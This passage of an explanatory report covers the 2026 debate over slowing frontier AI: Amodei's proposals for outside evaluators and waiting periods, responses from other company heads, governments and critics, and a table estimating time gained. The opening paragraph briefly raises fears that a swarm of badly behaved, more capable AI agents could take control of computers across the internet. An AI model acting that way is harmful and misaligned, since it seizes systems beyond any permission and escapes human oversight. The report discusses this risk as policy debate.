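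By September 2026 the head of a leading AI company had decided that companies were not leaving enough time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of equally badly behaved but more capable agents could take control of computers across the whole internet.

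Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He did not ask for a halt to training, but he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he thought it made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He wrote that it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" of information about what can go wrong.

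He agrees with Narayanan, Kapoor and Shah that people can learn from small failures, but he denies that engineers have time to work this way. If the next system arrives before engineers understand the last one's faults, they will be applying old corrections to a system that may need different ones.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", without backing any particular policy. The article also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and responsible.

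Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei had given it some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Shah had not expected countries to race with no thought for safety. Neither government's response quite amounts to that, but both treated the pace of AI as a question of who would be ahead.

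On November 30 Amodei committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the law, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its own next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14 days absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears.

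| Waiting period for each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's commitment) | 84 days |
| 60 days (shortest period proposed for the law) | 360 days |
| 90 days (longest period proposed for the law) | 540 days |

On this assumption, the legal proposal would gain 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the one to two years that Amodei had said would help. Anthropic's own commitment would gain less than three months. Both figures are probably too high, because engineers could keep using the previous model for research while they waited.

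Others doubted that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so taking that long would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

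In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can also make the risks of much more powerful systems very small. The two therefore agree about most of the evidence in earlier sections but disagree about how far it applies to more powerful systems.

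Whether people keep control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can be willing to do this for days or weeks after an incident, while its competitors are also under pressure to be careful. No company has yet held back its best models for a year because of faults it could not explain. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The evaluators he proposes would check the company's practices, report incidents and help assess its models, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop unless a law required it to stop.
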